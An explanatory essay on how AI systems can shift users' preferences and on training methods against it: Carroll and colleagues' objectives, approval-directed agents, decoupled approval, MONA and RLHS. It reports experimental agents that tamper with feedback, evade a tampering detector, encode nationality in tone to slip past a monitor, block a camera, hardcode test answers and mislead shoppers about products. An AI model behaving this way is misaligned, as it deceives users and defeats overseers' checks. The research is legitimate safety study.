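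Derek's case reverses the verdict on real-time reward, because an assistant that maximises it takes his later unhappiness into account and leaves him alone. Final reward leads to an odder plan, in which the assistant makes him write until the last step and then stops. Presumably this restores his ambition in time for him to look back on the poetry with approval.

### Natural change, short horizons and ideal judges

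Four of the remaining objectives try to keep the advantages of these three while removing their faults.

Natural-shifts reward accounts for how people change without a system's influence. It scores each step using the state the person would have been in at that step if the system had done nothing. The system maximises the expected value of Σₜ *R*(φₜ, *t*), where φₜ is that hypothetical state. For a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist, the first step uses his scores as a conspiracy theorist, but the next two use the scores of the natural Bob he would have become. The best plan is to show him the material once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This delays his recovery but doesn't prevent it. However, the objective doesn't reward helping someone develop views they wouldn't have reached alone. It also fails Derek, who would have remained ambitious if left alone, so the scores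 still reflect his ambition and favour poetry.

Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids influence. The system maximises Σₜ *R*(θₜ, *t*), but only over policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. This guarantees that the system won't convert Bob or make Derek miserable. It also rules out a tutor who gives pupils a taste for mathematics they wouldn't otherwise have. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

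Under myopic reward, the system still judges actions by the person's present views, but it doesn't plan ahead. At each step, it maximises only *R*(θₜ, *t*). It leaves natural Bob alone, but it keeps giving converted Bob conspiracy theories and pushes Derek into poetry because his present self approves. It can also favour a misleading headline, since that can win the next click. A system that never looks beyond one step may also be much less useful.

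Standard training on human comparisons resembles myopic reward if each complete reply counts as one step, and final reward if each word does. Carroll and colleagues say that matching their objectives to existing methods always requires simplifying assumptions. For example, the system must be able to tell from the context which cognitive state a person is in, and people in the same state must change in the same ways. Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward function will mix the views of many people in many states, and may not match the views of any one person.

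With privileged reward, the designer chooses one judge, θ⋆, and maximises Σₜ *R*(θ⋆, *t*). Choosing natural Bob gives the intuitively right answer in his case. More ambitious versions use an ideal judge whom no real person could become. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), for instance, is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier proposed an observer who knows everything. A developer can't collect ratings from such a judge, so they must guess them. A real judge can also be a poor choice. Privileging ambitious Derek leads to the same unhappy life as initial reward.

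### Acting only when every self agrees

The last objective, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between the selves by requiring all of them to agree. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as inaction:

E[Σₜ *R*(θ, *t*) | π] ≥ E[Σₜ *R*(θ, *t*) | inaction], for every θ in Θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves agree with the present one that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. The cook's 10 doesn't have to mean the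 same as the teacher's 10, because the system only compares scores given by the same self.

Inaction always passes the test because it is compared with itself, and it is often the only option that passes. Natural Bob gives three steps of inaction a score of 30 and any plan that includes conspiracy theories a lower score, so he vetoes every such plan. The table shows which policy each objective recommends for a system that has three steps with Bob. Where there are two numbers, the first is the score of the recommended policy and the second is the score of following the opposite policy at every step.

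| Objective | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show (+100, against +30) | Show (+300, against −80) |
| Final | Show (+300, against +30) | Show (+300, against +30) |
| Initial | Do nothing (+30, against −300) | Show (+300, against −300) |
| Natural-shifts | Do nothing (+30, against −300) | Show once, then stop (+120, against −80 for doing nothing) |
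| Constrained real-time | Do nothing (+30) | Do nothing (−80) |
| Myopic | Do nothing (+10 a step, against −100) | Show (+100 a step, against −100) |
| Privileged, natural Bob | Do nothing (+30, against −300) | Do nothing (+30, against −300) |
| Privileged, converted Bob | Show (+300, against −300) | Show (+300, against −300) |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing |

ParetoUD requires an action to be acceptable to every self the system could turn a person into, including selves that only manipulation would produce. If a tutor could make a pupil hate reading, it may teach the pupil to read only if the version who hates reading would also approve. More capable systems can change people in more ways, so the test may become harder to pass as systems improve. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very conservative. They suggest that a designer who can find no action that every self would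 welcome should ask whether to build the system at all.

They also describe the test as generalising Pettigrew's requirement that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. But the nudge towards parenthood in Pettigrew's example would pass the test, since the person prefers parenthood both before and after, even though the nudge leads to a life that the person values far less.

This is the reverse of the case in which both selves wanted inaction but real-time reward favoured influence. In both cases, the selves agree on one choice, but comparing their scores on a single scale favours the other. Carroll and colleagues would follow the agreement, out of respect for the person's autonomy, while Pettigrew would follow the weighted average. Anyone who doubts that the two selves' scores are comparable has good reason to side with Carroll and colleagues.

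*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Pettigrew's weighted average, which isn't among the eight objectives, to support a case against freezing people's preferences. In Bob's case, doing nothing scores 30 under this average, since he keeps his natural views throughout. If his converted selves have a combined weight of *w*, showing him the material scores −300(1 − *w*) + 300*w*, or 600*w* − 300, which is more than 30 when *w* is above 0.55. Giving Bob equal weight at each of the three steps makes *w* two thirds, so equal weights favour converting him, as they favoured coming to approve of oppression in the earlier example.

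### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and sitting on her couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will energise her, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. When tired, Diana gives −100 to a nudge and +10 to being left alone. When energised, she gives +100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it to.

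Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana. No objective that depends only on the formal structure can do both, because the states, actions, transitions and scores are identical in the two cases. If a designer thinks Bob's natural self and Diana's energised self are the right judges, any such objective will make a system that might meet either person behave wrongly towards one of them. Some people would leave Diana alone too, because they think she is entitled to an evening on the couch. They avoid the contradiction here, but will probably meet it in another case, such as that of a student who needs persuading to attend the first few classes of a course she comes to love.

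An obvious objection is that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and change Bob by misleading him, whereas exercise changes Diana without misleading her. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model is incomplete, but think it would be very hard to include everything morally relevant and to learn it from people's feedback. An objective for a general-purpose assistant would also have to work in situations its designers hadn't thought of.

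*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar view from the study of people whose moral judgments change over time. It argues that an AI system should follow some changes and perhaps ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. If a person's later decisions differ because they have formed a settled view, the system should follow the later ones. A developer could instead give some judgments less weight, but would still need to know which kind of change had occurred.

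### How far the results reach

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which does not prove that no acceptable objective exists. Their examples are small and use scores they chose as plausible results of asking people. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the person moves between states. In practice, a developer would have to estimate both, perhaps by pooling data from many people. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the selves still disagree even when the designer knows exactly what each self would say.

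Defining the inaction policy is a more serious difficulty. "Doing nothing" has a clear meaning when an assistant can stay silent, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers have compared such feeds with posts in chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. Whether a feed counts as influencing its users depends on which baseline is used, and so does what the constrained objective allows.

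The framework also can't directly express preferences about how a person changes. Its reward functions score the system's actions and their results in the world, but not the move from one cognitive state to another. A person might welcome a change of mind that came from a good argument but object to the same change if it came from flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences in future work. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

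Kanwal and Tran have since built on the framework. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and they regard influence as unavoidable. Their model separates the system's actions from the way its designers present information and options. The system then maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, within five limits:

- It must not cause too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments.
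- The person must not regret the course of events too much at the end.
- The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Factual errors behind those preferences must not be expected to grow.
- The system should preserve the person's options when it is unsure what they want.

The limit on preference change applies to the distance between the person's expected preferences under the policy and under the baseline. That distance must stay below one threshold at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay below another. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, it could be the progress a pupil would make with a human tutor.

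The limit on factual error distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, since the conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs and the nudge need not give Diana any. Someone still has to decide what counts as an error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. The limit on regret, like final reward, relies on the person's last state, and Bob regrets nothing once he is converted. The watch advert from the opening example could pass both limits, since its viewer may believe nothing false and is delighted with the result. The limit on preference change might stop it, but Kanwal and Tran leave the thresholds and the baseline for others to choose. They also concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence, because leaving their preferences alone may do more harm than changing them.

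## Collecting the overseer's judgment before the action takes effect

People rate an action according to their views when they are asked. A developer who prefers the pre-action standard therefore needs ratings that the action can't have altered. The developer can ask the overseer about a proposal before the agent carries it out, have the agent predict what the overseer would say, or ask the overseer about an action that the agent didn't take.

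### Predicting what Hugh would say

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, acts on a prediction of Hugh's ratings, so nobody has to show Hugh the watch advert to learn what he would say about it. In the simplest version Christiano describes on Arbital, the predictions come from a system that can estimate the probability of any English sentence. This system estimates what number from 0 to 1 Hugh would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

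Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good the decisions can be. Christiano thinks the design is still useful because the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that the real Hugh would have to make in seconds, consult assistants and powerful computers, and judge very small choices, such as which line of a chess game to examine next.

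Hugh's ratings also have to suit decisions made under uncertainty. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends that Hugh judge the action by the risk as Arthur sees it, make the ratings reflect how bad a mistake would be, or preferably do both. For example, Hugh could give 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, so that detouring has a higher expected rating than crossing.

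Christiano limits Hugh to a few hours of reflection because longer reflection might change him, for example by convincing him that he was living in a simulation. But the limit also restricts what Hugh can work out. A few hours are plenty for judging an advert, but may not be enough for judging a plan that a much faster system has developed through the equivalent of years of work.

### What Hugh would say now and what he will enter later

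The design becomes ambiguous when Arthur learns from examples. Hugh sometimes enters a rating for an action from some past moment, and Arthur uses these ratings to predict the rating of each available action. Christiano notes that a clever enough Arthur will eventually learn that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh enters afterwards, which may differ from what he would have said at the time.

Suppose that before Hugh sees the advert, he rates it 0.2 and a plain report on watches 0.6. After seeing it, he rates the advert 0.9 and the report still 0.6. The report scores higher (0.6 to 0.2) if Arthur predicts what Hugh would say now, but the advert scores higher (0.9 to 0.6) if Arthur predicts what Hugh will enter after each action. In both cases Arthur predicts accurately and looks only one step ahead. Past ratings may not show which prediction the developer wanted, because both fit those ratings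 equally well if no earlier action changed Hugh's mind.

Because Hugh's later entries depend on what Arthur does, Arthur's choice can also become self-fulfilling. Suppose Arthur makes one forecast of the Hugh who will later enter ratings, instead of a separate forecast for each action. If *p* is the probability that Arthur will show the advert, the advert's expected rating is

0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*,

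which is above 0.6 when *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. If Arthur expects to give the report, the report has the highest predicted rating. If Arthur expects to show the advert, the advert does. Either expectation leads Arthur to confirm it. This Arthur never acts in order to change Hugh's ratings, which may be what Christiano meant by saying that Arthur makes no effort to manipulate them, but it can still settle into showing the advert.

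### Judging plans with the current overseer

Later writers explained approval-direction by comparing it with a simpler problem, wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by interfering with the source of the reward. An agent that tries to maximise the future output of its reward system has reason to tamper with it, but one that scores plans with its current reward system doesn't, because tampering usually scores badly by current standards. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, described approval-direction as a similar solution for cases where the agent could manipulate a person. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, restates it as using the current human to evaluate plans. That human would generally score a plan to brainwash them low, because they haven't yet been brainwashed.

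Demski and Byrnes both point out two difficulties. The first is that people can't inspect every plan. Byrnes thinks a powerful system would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned imitation would have to stand in for the overseer, and the two might disagree. The second is that the imitation is limited to what the overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that would mean nothing to the overseer.

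Byrnes doubts that Christiano's proposed training methods would solve these problems, but he finds a human parallel for the basic idea. In his example, Alex greatly admires a man, also named Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by deceiving him, but thinking about doing so makes Alex imagine Hugh's disapproval. This makes the plan less appealing, even if the real Hugh would never find out. The example suggests that a mind can be swayed by the disapproval it imagines, though people do sometimes deceive their heroes. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

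A commenter on the post asked what would correct the imagined judge if its approval diverged from what is good. If nothing the real Hugh says can alter the imagined judge, its views are locked in. Alex can't manipulate them, but Hugh can't correct them either when he has good reason to change his mind.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wanted a training method that would work even if the agent could affect every feedback channel. One of their examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and learns to make the user easier to satisfy. They first considered having a person rate each proposed action before the agent acts. This stops an action from altering its own rating, but someone has to be available at every step.

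Their alternative, decoupled approval, lets the overseer answer later. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state *s*.
2. It samples an action *a* from its policy π and carries it out.
3. It independently samples an action *k* from the same policy and asks the overseer how good *k* would be in *s*.
4. It receives a rating *D*, which *a* may have distorted, and uses it to adjust the policy's parameters ψ:

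ψ ← ψ + η*D*∇log π(*k* | *s*).

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. Ordinary training on approval makes the same adjustment, except that *k* is always the action the agent has just taken. An agent trained this way therefore learns about the advert only from people who have just seen it.

Suppose that the advert puts Hugh in such a good mood that he adds 0.7 to his next rating, and that his ratings can go above 1. The agent shows the advert half the time and gives the report the other half.

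| Hugh is asked about | After receiving the report | After seeing the advert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| The advert | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Ordinary training compares the report's 0.6 with the advert's 0.9, so it favours the advert. Decoupled approval compares the averages, and the report's is 0.4 higher, the same gap as before the advert affected Hugh's mood.

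Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for distortions that add the same amount to every rating, whichever action the question is about. Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the undistorted approval and *c*(*s′*) the amount added in the next state, *s′*. The average adjustment is then proportional to

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s′*))∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*)∇log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*(*s′*)] × E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)].

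The last term splits into two factors because *s′* depends on the action taken, and the agent sampled *k* independently of that action. The second factor is zero because the actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. On average, the distortion therefore does not affect what the agent learns. The paper also proves that a second version, based on a method called Q-learning, eventually learns the correct differences in approval between actions.

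The proofs concern learning what the overseer approves of. Learning this produces good long-term results only if the overseer also understands the environment well enough to rate actions accurately. Rating accurately may be harder with decoupled approval, because the overseer has to imagine the results of an action that the agent didn't take.

### Testing decoupled approval

In the main experiment, an agent collects apples in a simulated three-dimensional room. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The agent receives feedback as a number, represented by the distance between two blocks in the room, and can corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number was ever wrong by more than 10.

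| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the two blocks a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode. Training on approval one step at a time accounted for most of the improvement. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of the agent that had nothing to gain from it. In the Q-learning version, it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

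The results are averages of only two training runs per method. A more important limitation is that the overseer was a neural network trained beforehand on the true rewards, and moving the blocks never changed its judgments. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling can stop an agent from learning to corrupt the messages of a stable overseer, but it doesn't test what happens when the agent's actions change the overseer's judgments.

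### When the overseer stays changed

The watch advert raises Hugh's rating of the advert but not his rating of the report. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that it violates their assumption. In the first table, both ratings of the report would become 0.6, so the averages would be 0.6 for the report and 0.55 for the advert. Training would still favour the report, but only because the agent shows the advert half the time. If the agent showed it more than 4/7 of the time, the same threshold as in Arthur's self-fulfilling forecast, training would favour the advert. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupled approval may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

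That calculation assumes Hugh returns to normal after every step. If the advert converts him permanently, the converted Hugh answers every later question, whichever action the agent has just taken. An agent that chooses at random between the advert and the report has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten steps without converting him. Once converted, he rates the advert 0.9 and the report 0.6, even when he is asked about an independently chosen action.

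A steady supply of new users helps somewhat. Suppose each user has ten exchanges with an assistant that can't tell who has already seen the advert. If it shows the advert in 10% of exchanges, about 41% of ratings come from converted users, and training still favours the report. If it shows the advert in 20%, about 64% do, and training favours the advert. The threshold above which training favours the advert falls from 57% of exchanges to about 16%.

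The theorem can still apply if the developer treats Hugh's conversion as part of the state *s*, because the converted Hugh's opinions then count as accurate approval. But this only guarantees that the agent will learn to please the converted Hugh. If the original Hugh's opinions count as accurate, the conversion distorts one rating and not the other, and the theorem doesn't apply. Decoupled approval can therefore cope with an assistant that makes its user permanently more generous, but not with one that gives them tastes that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues mention both possibilities in their personal assistant example.

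A developer could get stronger protection by taking ratings only from people the agent hasn't influenced. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a similar rule for question-answering systems, under which answers that a supervisor reads never produce training feedback. For an assistant, people who never use it could rate descriptions of its proposed actions. Their views would stay independent of its past actions, but they might not know what a particular user cares about.

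### Replacing later reward with a forecast

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, also trains an agent one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues developed it against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up later rewards, MONA uses the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In state *s*, the agent is trained to choose the action *a* that maximises

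*r*_I(*s*, *a*) + *r*_A(*s*, *a*),

where *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is the forecast. The converted user's later ratings, which made the advert pay for an agent that added up approval, therefore don't count towards the advert's score.

The forecast must not use the action's observed results, because Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking can return if it does. Under the safest and most restrictive rule, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a looser rule will often be better: the overseer predicts how useful the action would be if the agent carried on with the task. The overseer could also hire a research team or set up a prediction market to make the forecast. This would allow more ambitious plans, but traders might correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the agent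 would get it by cheating.

Even a forecast made before the action can apply the post-influence standard. If traders in a prediction market were asked how satisfied Hugh will be with the advert in a month, they would correctly predict that he will be delighted, but they would be predicting his judgment after the advert had changed his views. A developer who wants the pre-action standard must instead ask how good the predicted results are according to Hugh's present preferences.

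### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks designed to reward cheating over several steps. In the main comparisons, both training methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected what the agent learned about earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the full problem. On average over ten training runs with each method, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. The agent's first action set the standard for its second, and MONA removed the benefit of setting an easy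 standard because a better score for the code no longer increased the reward for writing the tests.

In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still scored nearly perfectly by hiding nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, it scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

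In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. Data released by Farquhar and colleagues for the neural-network version show that, by the end of training, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA hacked the reward in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

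The forecast in this grid task came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so it was much better guidance than most overseers could give. Even when Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of noise to the forecast, they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without reward hacking, though it sometimes had to be longer than one step. None of the three tasks tested whether an agent would change what a person wants.

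### Influence that remains

MONA doesn't remove the reward for misleading the overseer within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, where a chatbot chooses a reply because it matches the user's beliefs. Letting the agent explain its proposal helps the overseer understand it, but can make the agent more likely to mislead the overseer. If a persuasive description raises Hugh's rating of the advert from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent has influenced his judgment even though he gave it before seeing the advert.

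In a reply to comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Rohin Shah suggested a small relaxation for agents that operate computers, in which the overseer sees the immediate result of each action before judging it. This would help the overseer catch simple mistakes, such as clicking the menu link when booking a restaurant table. It seems safe when the result is a web page, but less so when the action is showing the overseer an advert, which may change their mind before they judge the action.

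Small changes can also add up without any single step looking bad. Hugh might approve of one article about watches today, a slightly more enthusiastic one tomorrow, and eventually the advert he would have refused at the start. He rates each step beforehand, but by then the earlier steps have changed him. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that every step on the way to a harmful result might look best to the people rating it. Christiano argued that an overseer can become wiser while their values stay stable, and that an approval-directed agent can help them do so. But an agent could also change the overseer's values, as the articles do to Hugh. A developer could have Hugh's original self judge the whole sequence, but that would risk locking in his original views.

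### Later work and the cost of foresight

The forecasts in MONA's experiments came from language models, programmed rules or an ideal policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried learned approval in the grid task. This addresses, on a small scale, Byrnes's worry about a learned substitute. Two simple models estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of reward hacking, and the agent's reward was the difference between them. The best learned version never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

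This result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at most of the task has few chances to cheat. Heath used 1,536 training steps for this version, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced either a more useful agent or one that cheated.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers probably didn't yet need MONA and should try better monitoring first. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI agents as often cheating, for example by writing fixed answers to automated tests or exploiting flaws in the tests. This strengthens the case for stronger measures, though MONA doesn't protect against cheating that takes only one step, as some of these methods can. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*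 (2026), lists MONA among the ways to address deception by agents. Shah said his team had also tried more realistic settings, but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models.

A drawback of every method in this section is that the agent gains nothing from a good action if the overseer can't see its merit in advance. On the loan task, MONA scored 70% instead of nearly perfectly, but this was acceptable because the extra accuracy came from using nationality. Applying the same approach to AlphaGo's 37th move would have meant losing a brilliant play.

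The overseer doesn't need to be able to invent the action, because recognising a good plan is often easier than thinking of one. An agent can explain an unfamiliar strategy, and Christiano's imagined overseer, Hugh, can take hours to study it. But explanations may not help when the benefit depends on a taste the overseer hasn't acquired. An assistant could tell the eighteen-year-old who finds string quartets dull that she will probably love them in four years. She may believe the forecast and still give the lesson a low rating if she doesn't already want to become someone who loves them.

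## When judgment after the fact is needed

Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice at the end of the conversation hasn't yet received the product. Their rating depends partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that training on such ratings can teach a model to mislead customers, and that having customers rate the advice after they learn what they have bought removes much of the problem.

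### Rating the advice or the result

RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Making people live with bad purchases in order to collect their ratings would be slow and unkind, so the method simulates the consequences:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needs.
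3. The evaluator learns this outcome and then judges the chatbot's service.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgments in the usual way.

Let *s* be the state of the world, including the television's true resolution, and *z* the customer's state of mind after the conversation. Liang and colleagues write θᴴ for the customer's preferences. This covers less than Carroll and colleagues' θ, because beliefs and emotions belong to *z*. If *U*(*s*, *z*; θᴴ) is how well things can be expected to go for the customer from that point, the two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

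Foresight value = E[*U*(*s*, *z*; θᴴ)], with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs.

Hindsight value = E[*U*(*s*, *z*; θᴴ)], with *s* drawn from the world model.

The chatbot can raise the first formula's value by making the customer too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the second's as long as the world model never sees what the chatbot said. The customer's state of mind affects the second formula only through what they go on to do.

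Suppose a shop has one television, with a 20% chance of having the 8K resolution a customer needs. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the television is 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure of it and buys. The expected value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 by the customer's estimate, but 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 by the world model's, which uses the 20% chance. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer leaves and both values are 0. The false claim therefore scores higher than the admission in foresight ratings but lower in hindsight ratings.

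The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it wrongly put the chance of 8K at 30%, the false claim would still score −0.4. Its mistakes add error to the ratings, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about them.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. They assume that the evaluator compares two outcomes using the standard sigmoid rule for human preferences, and that each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, the difference between the two outcomes' scores is wrong by at most

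γ^(*N*+1)(*r*_max − *r*_min)/(1 − γ),

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 9 when *N* is 0, which is how they classify ordinary training on human feedback. It is at most about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof uses one reward function throughout. If the evaluator's preferences changed along the way, seeing more steps wouldn't settle whose preferences should score them.

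### The shopping assistant

The main experiments used a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. A customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of the features, though some entries were unspecified. The customer could learn about the features only by asking the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions were suitable, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored about 0.77.

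The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models even when the study appeared. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the service at pairs of shops, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the main version, called partial hindsight, it received information about only the product the customer had bought.

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have released the version of the Llama-2-7B chatbot that served customers worst. The version trained on immediate ratings with a standard reinforcement learning method had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average true utility was −0.71, so customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the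 outcomes instead, true utility was still 0.12.

In one conversation, a customer needed 8K resolution at the lowest price. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television and said it was 8K, though its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television, the cheapest one known to be 8K. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice, where training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. The shopping training also affected results on unrelated tests. On tests for false statements, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight 0.50.

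They then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, half with each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
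|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after any outcome was revealed | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so participants had little idea at that point which chatbot had served them well. This result supports the main claim better than the simulations do, because real people made the decisions and gave the ratings. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten scenarios from the training data to 30 people. In every scenario, the majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B.

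### New information, same wants

In hindsight, these shoppers learned one new fact, whether the product met their requirement. What they wanted had no chance to change, because the experimenters had assigned the requirement and a typical session lasted about five minutes. Someone told to find an 8K television still wanted one after learning they had bought a 4K model. Like the Go experts who changed their minds about AlphaGo's 37th move, the shoppers knew more but had the same goal.

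Even then, training with hindsight corrected only the problems that the evaluator could see. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so an evaluator with partial hindsight would see a satisfied customer but not the $180 overpayment. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight. Showing the evaluator all the options would reveal the overpayment, but people outside an experiment rarely learn about all the options they didn't choose.

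The watch advert is harder because, as with the prediction market's forecast of Hugh's satisfaction, the verdict on a simulated outcome depends on whether the evaluator applies the user's original wants or their later ones. The formula contains only one θᴴ, so it doesn't specify which to use. Simulation still has an advantage over waiting for the real outcome, since someone who only reads about an obsession hasn't acquired it.

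### The paperclip advert

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine someone who watches a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. Judged by the viewer's later conclusions, the advert did a lot of good. The viewer can review their own reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

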